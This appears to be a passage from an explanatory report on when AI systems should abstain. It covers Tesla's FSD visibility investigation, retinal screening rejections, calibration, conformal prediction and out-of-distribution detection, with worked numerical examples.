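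The nine crashes do not show how often the detector fails. The agency looked for crashes in poor visibility, so its count would leave out times when an alert came early and the driver took over. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times cars met such conditions with FSD running. The agency also believes that crashes may have been under-reported for part of the period, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently.

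A faulty detector can create gaps in such records. If a company searches its logs for crashes in which the car flagged poor visibility, it will miss those in which the detector failed, so the worse the detector is, the fewer crashes the company will find. NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash avoids this problem by also including crashes where a later assessment found reduced visibility or a customer alleged it.

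Tesla places some of the responsibility on drivers. According to Newsday, the company has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. Its manual contains such warnings. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists rain, snow, direct sun and fog among the conditions that can significantly degrade performance, and Tesla warns there that the system may fail to detect objects because something covers a camera. Tesla also told investors in an April 2025 call that it had made a breakthrough, direct photon counting, that eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

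On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several would supply the evidence that the crash reports lack. The agency asked for:

- the miles driven each month with FSD and in other modes
- the number of images of fog, glare and dust in the data that Tesla used to train and test two versions of its detector
- each version's threshold, with its counts of correct flags, false alarms and misses
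- the conditions that the system recognises and keeps driving in, those in which it hands over to the driver, and those it cannot recognise at all

It also wanted everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how the company understood the limits of cameras.

The agency also listed fifteen examples of Tesla's public statements and asked whether each one matched what the system can do. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, the company wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. These statements are hard to reconcile with the manual and leave drivers without a clear set of operating conditions to compare with the weather.

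The investigation was still open in August 2026. Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes and changes to the detector. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) set a new deadline of 23 September. An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek, and ends with the agency either closing the case or pressing for a recall. On that schedule, a decision would come by about September 2027.

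### How early a warning has to come

A detector can raise a correct flag and still fail, if nobody has time to respond. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 150 metres away, and glare hides that vehicle from the cameras. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 metres, so the driver has to start braking within the next 75 metres, or 2.5 seconds. The time left for the software is:

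time for detection and alert = 2.5 seconds − driver's reaction time

The software has one second to alert an attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds, but no time to alert one who needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. A test that ignored timing would count an alert after two seconds as a correct detection, even though neither driver could then brake in time to avoid a collision.

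NHTSA asked separately how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, to alert the driver, and to switch itself off after the alert. The answers would show which stage causes the delay. A slow classifier and a rule that requires several seconds of bad images before an alert can make warnings equally late, but they need different repairs.

The form of the alert affects how long the driver takes to respond. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed*, on the Tesla enthusiast site Not Tesla App, suggests the warnings were revised because rain, snow or dirt could set off several in quick succession, and the sounds distracted drivers more than they helped. The new message names the camera with limited visibility, which is useful to a driver who can stop and clean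 it. But a driver looking out of the side window will probably notice a chime sooner than yellow text. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise when they need to take over.

A false alarm can be dangerous on the road, because a car that slows down for fog that isn't there creates a hazard for the traffic behind it. A higher detection threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays some warnings that drivers need. The agency has also asked Tesla for details of every change it made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the braking they caused.

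How quickly drivers react also depends on what they think they are allowed to do. A warning designed for a driver who is watching the road may come too late for one who is reading a message. When a user asked whether they could text while using one version of FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves.

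### Rejected photographs in eye clinics

Automated eye screening allows much more time to correct a bad image. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices any loss of sight. In a screening clinic, an operator photographs each retina, and software looks for signs of this damage once the photographs pass a quality check. If a photograph fails, the patient is still in the chair, so the operator can refocus, clean the lens or use drops to widen the pupil before trying again.

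*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that supported US approval of the first fully automated system of this kind. Among 852 participants with a complete grading by experts, the system gave a result for 819, or 96.1%. The 3.9% without a result is a favourable estimate of the rejection rate, because it leaves out people whose eyes the experts could not fully grade either.

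Ordinary clinics had more trouble getting usable images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied an early deployment of a Google system at eleven clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. This figure is not directly comparable to the trial's 3.9%, which is a share of patients. If every patient had one photograph of each eye, a 21% rejection rate would leave between 21% and 42% of patients with at least one unusable image, depending on how often both of a patient's photographs failed.

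Much of the difference probably came from the lighting in the rooms. Retinal photography works best in the dark, when pupils widen, and only two of the eleven clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. For years, nurses had taken photographs in these conditions and specialists had read them. One nurse said she could still read some of the blurry images that the system rejected. The developers had set a strict standard to avoid wrong answers, so the system withheld results because of a weakness that the clinics' photographs already had.

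Unusable photographs mainly burdened patients. Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photograph was unusable had to see a specialist at another site, which could mean finding transport and losing a day's work. Some nurses, expecting needless trips, discouraged patients from joining the study. Retakes also took time in crowded clinics, and patients tolerated only a few bright flashes. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would first review the rejected photographs and the patient's records.

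A looser threshold would have spared patients some of those trips, but it would also have let the software grade images too poor to show early damage. Treating patients with rejected images as healthy would be worse. A cataract, for example, clouds the photograph and is more common in people with diabetes, so these patients may well need an eye examination more than average. Better lighting and help with retakes reduce rejections without loosening the threshold.

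## Measuring confidence and deciding when to abstain

A retinal photograph can pass the quality check and still leave it unclear whether the eye is diseased. The most common signal of this uncertainty is the model's confidence score. The score is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right, and someone has to decide how much confidence is enough to accept the model's answer.

### From raw scores to calibration error

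Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and gives one photograph raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the system answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.84. The formula does not guarantee that answers given with this confidence are right 84% of the time.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

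Developers can't check this at every possible value of p, so they sort test answers into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. This invented example has 1,000 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

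ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.10

This model is overconfident in every bin. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found the same fault in many image and text classifiers of the time, with calibration errors typically between 4% and 10%. A 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes had a calibration error of 16.5%, against 4.9% for an older, less accurate five-layer network. They suggest that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower its loss (the quantity that training minimises) by making the scores more extreme. In one run, the share of new photographs misclassified fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

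A model can have a low ECE and still give confidence scores that don't help decide when to abstain. If a model is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every case, its ECE is zero, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Averages within a bin can also hide differences between groups. If a model reports 80% confidence and is right for 90% of one group and 70% of another group of the same size, the bin shows no gap between confidence and accuracy.

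### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair, temperature scaling, changes a trained model's confidence with a single number, the temperature T:

share of class i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all classes j)

Developers apply it as follows:

1. They set aside labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. They run the model on these cases and store the raw scores.
3. They try different values of T and, for each one, calculate the average of −log(share given to the correct class).
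4. They keep the T with the lowest average and divide all future raw scores by it.

With T = 2, the photograph's raw scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its shares become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Suppose 100 held-out photographs had these scores, 60 of them cats and 40 dogs. Raising T from 1 to 2 would lower the average in step 3 from 0.97 to 0.86, and the new confidence of 63% would be close to the true accuracy of 60%.

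Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so "cat" stays on top and the model's accuracy is unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property. More flexible adjustments can also overfit. In Guo and colleagues' tests on the 100-class photographs, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while fitting a whole matrix of numbers raised it to 25.5%.

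The held-out cases need to include some that the model gets wrong. If it gets every case right, which can easily happen in a small set, lowering T always improves the average, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, so that scaling can never make the model more confident.

Temperature scaling does much less for the ranking of cases, which determines which answers a system withholds first. It can change that ranking only when there are more than two classes. For example, one photograph might have a single rival class 1 point behind the top raw score, while another has 100 rival classes, each 6 points behind. Raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 lowers confidence from 0.73 to 0.62 for the first photograph and from 0.80 to 0.17 for the second, which reverses their order. Such a change may or may not move wrong answers lower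 in the ranking. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis on abstention, Rabanser (2025) concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

Language models use the same formula each time they choose the next word, but users usually set the temperature by hand to vary the text. According to Mattei and Loureiro, these models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but step-by-step reasoning and later training by reinforcement learning both make their calibration worse.

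### Ambiguity and lack of data

A confidence of 0.5 can reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and researchers can't tell which from a single network's output probabilities. They often train an ensemble of several networks that start from different random weights, then check whether the networks' predictions agree.

The usual calculation relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread:

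H(p) = −(sum of p_i × log p_i over all classes i)

With two classes and natural logarithms, entropy runs from 0, when one class has the whole share, to 0.693, when both have half. The ensemble's uncertainty then splits into two parts:

total = H(average of the networks' shares)

aleatoric (ambiguity) = average of H(each network's shares)

epistemic (lack of data) = total − aleatoric

If every network gives a tumour a 50% chance of being malignant, the total entropy is 0.693 and all of it counts as ambiguity. If half the networks give 99% and the other half 1%, the average is still 50% and the total entropy is still 0.693. But each network's own entropy is only 0.056, so the remaining 0.637 counts as lack of data.

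Training and running several large networks takes a lot of compute. Rabanser instead uses copies of one network saved at different stages of its training, and reports state-of-the-art results for abstention. Monte Carlo dropout also reduces compute by using a single network, which it runs several times with random parts switched off each time.

Researchers dispute how well the split works. Networks trained on the same records can all learn the same mistake. Their agreement then makes the epistemic part close to zero, although better data would correct them. On an unfamiliar input, every network might give 50%, which the formula counts as ambiguity. The estimates are also hard to check, because a real patient's single outcome doesn't show how uncertain it was beforehand. Earlier work explored the method in synthetic data, where researchers can set the true ambiguity. *Benchmarking Uncertainty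 and its Disentanglement in Multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) examines the question in medical images. Total uncertainty is probably enough for deciding whether to abstain. The split matters more for choosing what to do next, because an error in it could lead developers to collect data that won't help.

### When abstaining costs less than answering

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs C_error and an abstention costs C_abstain. If the top answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × C_error on average. The system should therefore abstain when:

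p < 1 − C_abstain / C_error

If an error costs 50 and a specialist's review costs 5, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. An answer with a 96% chance of being right has an expected cost of 2, so the system should give it. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected cost of 10, so the system should request the review. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory of this trade-off to a 1970 paper by Chow, and the rule is usually called Chow's rule.

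The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. If an overconfident model assigns 0.95 to cases it gets right 80% of the time, the system will answer them all, and its average loss will be 10 per case instead of 5. Calibration therefore matters here even when it doesn't change the ranking.

Some errors also often do more harm than others. Suppose the harm of a missed illness is 100, that of a false alarm is 10 and that of a referral to a specialist is 4, and let q be the probability that the patient is ill. The answer "healthy" has an average harm of 100q, so it is better than a referral only if q is below 0.04. The answer "ill" has an average harm of 10(1 − q), so it is better than a referral only if q is above 0.6. A patient with a 10% chance of illness should therefore see a specialist, even though the model is 90% confident in "healthy". A single confidence threshold of, say, 80%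 would accept that answer.

Developers often don't know the costs in advance, so they look at the whole risk–coverage curve. Take ten test cases, ranked from most to least confident, in which the model is wrong on the fifth, ninth and tenth:

| Cases answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

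Because the model's fifth most confident answer is wrong, its risk is higher at 50% coverage than at 80%. A perfect ranking would have put all three errors last, for a risk of zero up to 70% coverage and 12.5% at 80%. The model's risk at 80% is also 12.5%, so a study that reported only that result would make its ranking look perfect.

Once the costs are known, the curve gives the best operating point:

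cost per case = C_error × risk × coverage + C_abstain × (1 − coverage)

With an error cost of 50 and a review cost of 5, the cheapest choice is to answer four of the ten cases, at 3 per case. If a review costs 20, it is cheaper to answer eight, at 9 per case. (A real curve needs hundreds of cases or more, since a single error moves this one a long way.)

The people who run a model can also abuse abstention. Rabanser shows that they can manipulate the model's uncertainty to deny people a service while its accuracy stays high. For example, a lender's model might be right about 95% of one group of applicants but report 55% confidence, and so always abstain. A calibration table for that group would show a 40-point gap between confidence and accuracy. As a defence, Rabanser proposes combining calibration checks with cryptographic proof of how the model produced its outputs.

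### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. Developers choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 10%, and set aside n labelled cases. For each case they calculate a score that is high when the model gave the correct class a low share. A common choice, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, also make, is:

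score = 1 − share given to the correct class

They sort the scores and find a cut-off:

q = the k-th smallest score, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a new case, the set contains every class whose share is at least 1 − q. With 19 held-out cases and α = 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.65, a class needs a share of at least 0.35 to enter the set. Shares of 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog give the set {cat}. Shares of 0.60 for cat and 0.40 for dog give {cat, dog}, which amounts to an abstention.

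The guarantee comes from counting. The new case has a score of its own, which nobody can calculate yet because its correct class is unknown. If the new case is like a random draw from the same pile as the 19 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, and in that event the set contains the correct class. In general, if no scores are tied:

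1 − α ≤ P(set contains the correct class) ≤ 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1)

Researchers also use the term "coverage" for this probability. This report uses "set coverage" instead, to distinguish it from the share of cases that a system answers.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out and new cases together would not change the probabilities. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a new treatment can break this assumption, and the formula cannot detect when this happens.

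Even when the assumption holds, a system with 95% set coverage can be right in fewer than 95% of its definite answers. With two classes, a set that contains both always includes the right one, so every miss is a wrong definite answer or an empty set. If a system gives definite answers for 50 of 100 patients and sets containing both classes for the other 50, five misses would make 10% of its definite answers wrong.

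### Why the average promises nothing to a group

The guarantee applies to the average over all cases. Suppose the sets contain the correct answer for 97% of 900 patients in a majority group and 77% of 100 patients in a minority group. The total is 873 + 77 = 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. This meets a 95% guarantee, although the minority group's miss rate is almost eight times the majority's.

Group-conditional conformal prediction calculates a separate cut-off for each group from that group's held-out cases. If the cut-off is 0.55 for the majority and 0.80 for the minority, a diagnosis needs a share of at least 0.45 to enter a majority patient's set but only 0.20 to enter a minority patient's. Each group gets the 95% guarantee, but the minority will probably get fewer definite answers.

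Each cut-off needs its own labelled data. For α = 5%, a group must have at least 19 held-out cases, and for α = 1% at least 99. With fewer, k exceeds n, no cut-off exists, and the system has to put every class in every set. Even with the minimum, coverage depends heavily on which cases were drawn, because the guarantee is an average over all the held-out samples that developers might have drawn. With 100 cases and α = 5%, the true set coverage is typically within about two percentage points of 95%, and with 19 cases it varies much more. To get 100 cases from a group that makes up 2% of patients, the hospital has to label about 5,000. Combining two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands gives 40 groups, which at 100 cases each would need 4,000 labelled cases even if all were equally common.

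The system must also know each patient's group, and developers have to choose the groups in advance. They can't avoid this choice by requiring the same guarantee for every possible patient. Mattei and Loureiro cite a 2021 paper by Foygel Barber and colleagues, which showed that such guarantees generally require sets too large to be useful without further assumptions about the data.

### Lung cancer slides

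Zhang and colleagues combined several of these methods in TRUECAM, software that wraps around an existing model. They tested it mainly on distinguishing two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on microscope slides. A slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small tiles.

TRUECAM has three parts. The first replaces the network's last layer and constrains the others so that uncertainty grows with a tile's distance from the training tiles. Estimating this uncertainty takes only one pass through the network. The second sorts the training tiles into three clusters and discards the one in which the two cancers are most mixed, which holds about two-thirds of all tiles. Many of the discarded tiles show inflammation or other tissue with no sign of either cancer. The third uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible diagnoses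 for each patient, and cases whose set includes both cancers go to a pathologist.

The main experiment trained a standard image network, Inception-v3, on slides from a public US archive. Each run used 100 patients to set the conformal cut-off and 89 others for testing. The ordinary network gave the wrong cancer type for 14 of the 89. With a 95% target, TRUECAM gave a wrong definite answer for fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15. Part of the gain came from better classification rather than abstention. Discarding the ambiguous tiles improved accuracy by 2.8% on this archive and 8.1% on a second one, while discarding the same number at random did not help.

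At a stricter target of 99%, a version without tile removal was wrong on only 1.9% of its definite answers, but most patients would still have needed a pathologist to decide. It gave 7 more correct definite answers than a network with Monte Carlo dropout, an increase of 23.4%, which implies a total of about 37 of the 89 patients. In the second archive, it gave around 30 more, an increase of 83.7%, which implies about 66 of 316. Larger models that other developers had pretrained on many kinds of tissue had lower error rates to begin with and abstained less for the same target.

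The test at the second archive set a new cut-off using 100 of that archive's patients, so it doesn't show that a cut-off from one hospital works at another. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over 20 trained networks and 500 random splits of the patients. A hospital would have one network and one group of 100 patients, so its set coverage could be a few percentage points off target.

TRUECAM had a smaller gap in average set size between racial groups than conformal prediction on the ordinary network. On the first archive with a 90% target, the gap was 42% smaller. But TRUECAM uses a single cut-off for everyone, so it doesn't guarantee a particular level of set coverage for any group. The researchers also didn't test how pathologists would respond to its abstentions.

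### Chest X-rays, finding by finding

An X-ray can show several problems at once, and a model's confidence can differ between them. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study in *Scientific Reports* whose system abstains separately on each finding. The system looks for four problems, calculates the entropy of each probability and withholds the finding if the entropy is too high. At 70% coverage on a large US dataset, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy among patients with the problem and the accuracy among those without it) rose by 0.07–0.09 for all four problems, which reduced the balanced error by 25–36%.

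Those figures imply that the balanced error on the remaining answers was still between about 12% and 27%. Although the system withheld 30% of findings, radiologists could have to check a larger share of the X-rays. If the system withheld each of the four findings independently, 76% of X-rays would have at least one to check (1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76). If the withheld findings always fell on the same X-rays, the figure would be 30%.

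Aperstein and colleagues describe what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with less favourable results. In that version, the system accepted an image if it was confident about at least one of the four findings. It could therefore accept an image because it was confident that the heart was not enlarged, even if it was uncertain about fluid in the lungs. On the same US dataset, the AUROC for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) fell from 0.733 to 0.680 after the system rejected 43% of cases, although the F1 score, another measure of accuracy, rose for all four findings.

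The entropy thresholds in that version ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. Since the maximum is 0.693, a threshold of 0.69 rejects only probabilities between about 0.46 and 0.54, and a threshold of 0.58 rejects those between about 0.27 and 0.73. Entropy is the same for a 10% chance of disease as for a 90% chance. Neither threshold would refer a patient with a 10% chance, even where a missed illness is so much worse than a referral that Chow's rule would refer that patient.

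### When the data shift

Temperatures, thresholds and conformal cut-offs are all set using past cases, and they can fail when new cases differ. Suppose half of the patients in a model's training data had pneumonia, and the model correctly puts the chance of pneumonia at 80% for a certain kind of X-ray, or odds of 4 to 1. At a clinic where only 10% of patients have pneumonia, the odds before the X-ray are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. If the disease looks the same in both places, the correct odds for this X-ray are 4 × 1/9 = 0.44, a probability of 31%, but the model will still give 80%.

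Changing the temperature can't fix this. With two classes, temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%, but at the new clinic an output of 50% should become 10%. Developers instead have to subtract a constant from the raw score for pneumonia, which is less safe than temperature scaling because it can change the model's answers.

Calibration also tends to get worse when the images themselves change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration worsened under such shifts. In the early chest X-ray study by Aperstein and colleagues, the procedure for choosing thresholds limited rejections to 25% by default. The system rejected 25% to 46% of cases in the US dataset, depending on the finding, but no more than about 3% in another dataset.

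A model used in a new place may still rank cases well even when its original threshold no longer works. PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires* describes a September 2026 study by Nazim-E-Alam of a model that detects pneumonia in children. The model was trained on X-rays from Guangzhou, China, where its threshold caught 95% of cases. On X-rays from Bangladesh and Vietnam, it still ranked the children usefully, but hardly any scores reached the threshold. This would be expected if scores fell for sick and healthy children alike, in which case a new threshold chosen using some labelled local cases could recover much of the performance.

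New labels can't help if the correct answer is missing from the model's list. Zhang and colleagues gave TRUECAM equal numbers of cancer slides and slides of normal lung tissue. Without a check for unfamiliar slides, set coverage fell to 47.7%, against a target of 95%. No set of cancer types can be correct for normal tissue, so meeting the target on the cancer slides alone would give 47.5% overall. Screening out 98% of the normal slides beforehand raised set coverage to 93.1%, but it also excluded 13.1% of the cancer slides.

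## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

TRUECAM had to screen out slides of normal lung tissue because none of its cancer labels could be right for them. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or kind of data than the training examples, and in-distribution otherwise. Most OOD detectors reuse numbers that a trained classifier has already computed, so they add little computation and need no examples of OOD inputs. Critics argue that this reuse is also why they often miss OOD inputs that resemble the known classes.

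### New appearances and new classes

An input can be unfamiliar because a known thing looks different or because the thing itself is new. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a model trained on pictures of dogs on grass that meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. This is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right label for each input does not:

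P(x) differs between training and use, but P(label | x) stays the same

A semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, such as a photo of a fox given to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The classifier may well label a dog in a raincoat correctly, since "dog" is one of its labels, but every label it can give the fox is wrong.

The difference affects how useful a flag is. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the model reads 950 of the first 1,000 images correctly, just as it did with the old one. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all 1,000, although only 50 of the answers are wrong. If the 1,000 images instead showed a disease missing from the model's list, all 1,000 flags would be useful. (Detectors of this kind judge one input at a time, and a slow change in which no single case looks odd requires tests on a whole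 stream of data.)

Researchers also separate near out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from far ones. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD inputs as closer to the known classes in meaning or appearance, and far-OOD inputs as more substantially different. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD.

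### What the scores measure

The simplest score is one minus the confidence score, and researchers usually name it after the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = 1 − (largest softmax share)

It is high when the model is undecided between the classes it knows. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so it discards their overall size. The energy score keeps it:

s(x) = −log(sum of exp(z_i) over all classes i)

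Raw scores of 2 and 0 give the same confidence, 0.88, as raw scores of 10 and 8. But the energy is −2.1 for the first pair and −10.1 for the second, so an energy detector rates the input with the lower raw scores as less like the training data.

Other detectors work with the network's features, the internal numbers from which its last layer computes the raw scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features f lie from the average features μ_c of the closest class c:

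s(x) = smallest value over all classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary within a class, so the same deviation raises the score more in a feature that varies little. For example, suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An input 3 units from the average in the first feature scores (3/3)² = 1, while an input 3 units from the average in the second scores (3/0.5)² = 36.

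This formula treats every class as an oval cloud of the same shape. A nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to individual training examples:

s(x) = distance from f to the k-th closest training example

The software has to store and search a large set of training features, which *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes as a practical drawback.

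Developers can also train a separate generative model, which learns what whole inputs look like and needs no class labels. Its score is high when the model finds few training inputs like the new one:

s(x) = −log p(x)

### Training with example outliers

None of these scores requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, but developers can supply some during training. In outlier exposure, they train the classifier to be undecided about a collection of outliers:

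loss = average error on training examples + α × average error on outliers

The classifier learns to assign equal probability to every class when the input is an outlier, so with ten classes, each gets 10%. The number α sets how much the outliers count in training.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested outlier exposure, which trains a model to be unsure about a wide range of unusual images. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The method improved the detection of most kinds of new class, but not of handwritten digits, probably because digits differ so much from the photographs used as outliers. It also made the classifier more than 10% less accurate on known classes whose appearance had changed. A model trained this way can become unsure about unusual images of classes it knows,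 such as dogs.

Developers can instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### How benchmarks are built

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, treats one collection of images as familiar and several others as OOD, and provides trained classifiers so that researchers can compare detectors on equal terms. Two of its four settings look like this:

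| Familiar images | Near-OOD images | Far-OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (other everyday objects and animals) | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | SSB-hard and NINCO (classes similar to the known ones) | iNaturalist (plants), textures, OpenImage-O (varied objects) |

Researchers usually report the AUROC and a miss rate, often called FPR95. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector fails to flag when its threshold lets 95% of familiar images through. Flagging images at random would miss 95% of OOD images at the same setting.

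The line between near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) images is partly a convention. Valdenegro-Toro lists iNaturalist as near to ImageNet, while OpenOOD lists it as far. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), OpenOOD's split for ImageNet is based on how hard the images are to detect rather than strictly on how similar they are in meaning. Detection scores on ImageNet are therefore lower for near-OOD images partly because the harder images were classed as near.

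Test sets meant to contain only OOD images can also include familiar ones. OpenOOD excluded 1,305 images from the far-OOD sets for CIFAR because they overlapped with the known classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a worse mistake in a test on scanned documents, which treated memos as OOD even though the model had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. After memos were removed from the training data and the model was retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

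### Current results for near and far cases

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared many detectors on OpenOOD. The table gives some of their AUROCs for standard image networks.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.930 |
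| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.965 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| Bounding boxes | 0.786 | 0.951 | 0.907 | 0.945 |

SCALE adjusts the network's features and then computes an energy-type score. It performs best of these five on ImageNet but worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-10. Rankings can change even more between networks. ASH, a related method, has an AUROC of 0.957 for far-OOD images on ImageNet with one common network, but 0.516 and 0.446 with two networks of a newer design. A developer who picks a detector from a published ranking therefore needs to test it on the network it will be used with.

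The bounding-box detector is Yahiaoui and colleagues' own, published in 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The software runs the training images through the network and records its features, along with summaries of earlier layers, such as how often each image filter responds.
2. It sorts the images of each class into clusters and stores the lowest and highest value of every number in each cluster. These ranges form the cluster's box.
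3. For a new image, it counts how many numbers fall outside their ranges, and takes the lowest count among the clusters of a class.
4. It averages these counts over all classes, weighted by the softmax shares.

If a number ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in a cluster and is 1.3 for the new image, the count increases by one. The boxes take less storage than a full set of training features, and the method beat the older distance-based detectors in most comparisons. On ImageNet, it missed 22% of far-OOD images, compared with 51% for softmax. Both detectors missed about 66% of near-OOD images, but the AUROC was slightly higher with the boxes.

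Some inputs are harder to detect than even these near cases. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test from mistakes in ImageNet itself. Annotators examined images that an earlier check had failed to match to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Using one strong classifier and the best of 21 detectors for each test set, the researchers found a miss rate of 1.2% on a set of plant photographs, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set. With only 655 images, the last figure could be off by about four points, but that is much smaller than the gaps between the test sets.

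### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot solve this problem. Softmax and energy scores measure whether the model is uncertain which known label applies, and feature distances measure whether an input produces unusual features. But a user who wants to detect out-of-distribution inputs needs to know whether the input came from a different source. Such inputs often do produce uncertainty or unusual features, but training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

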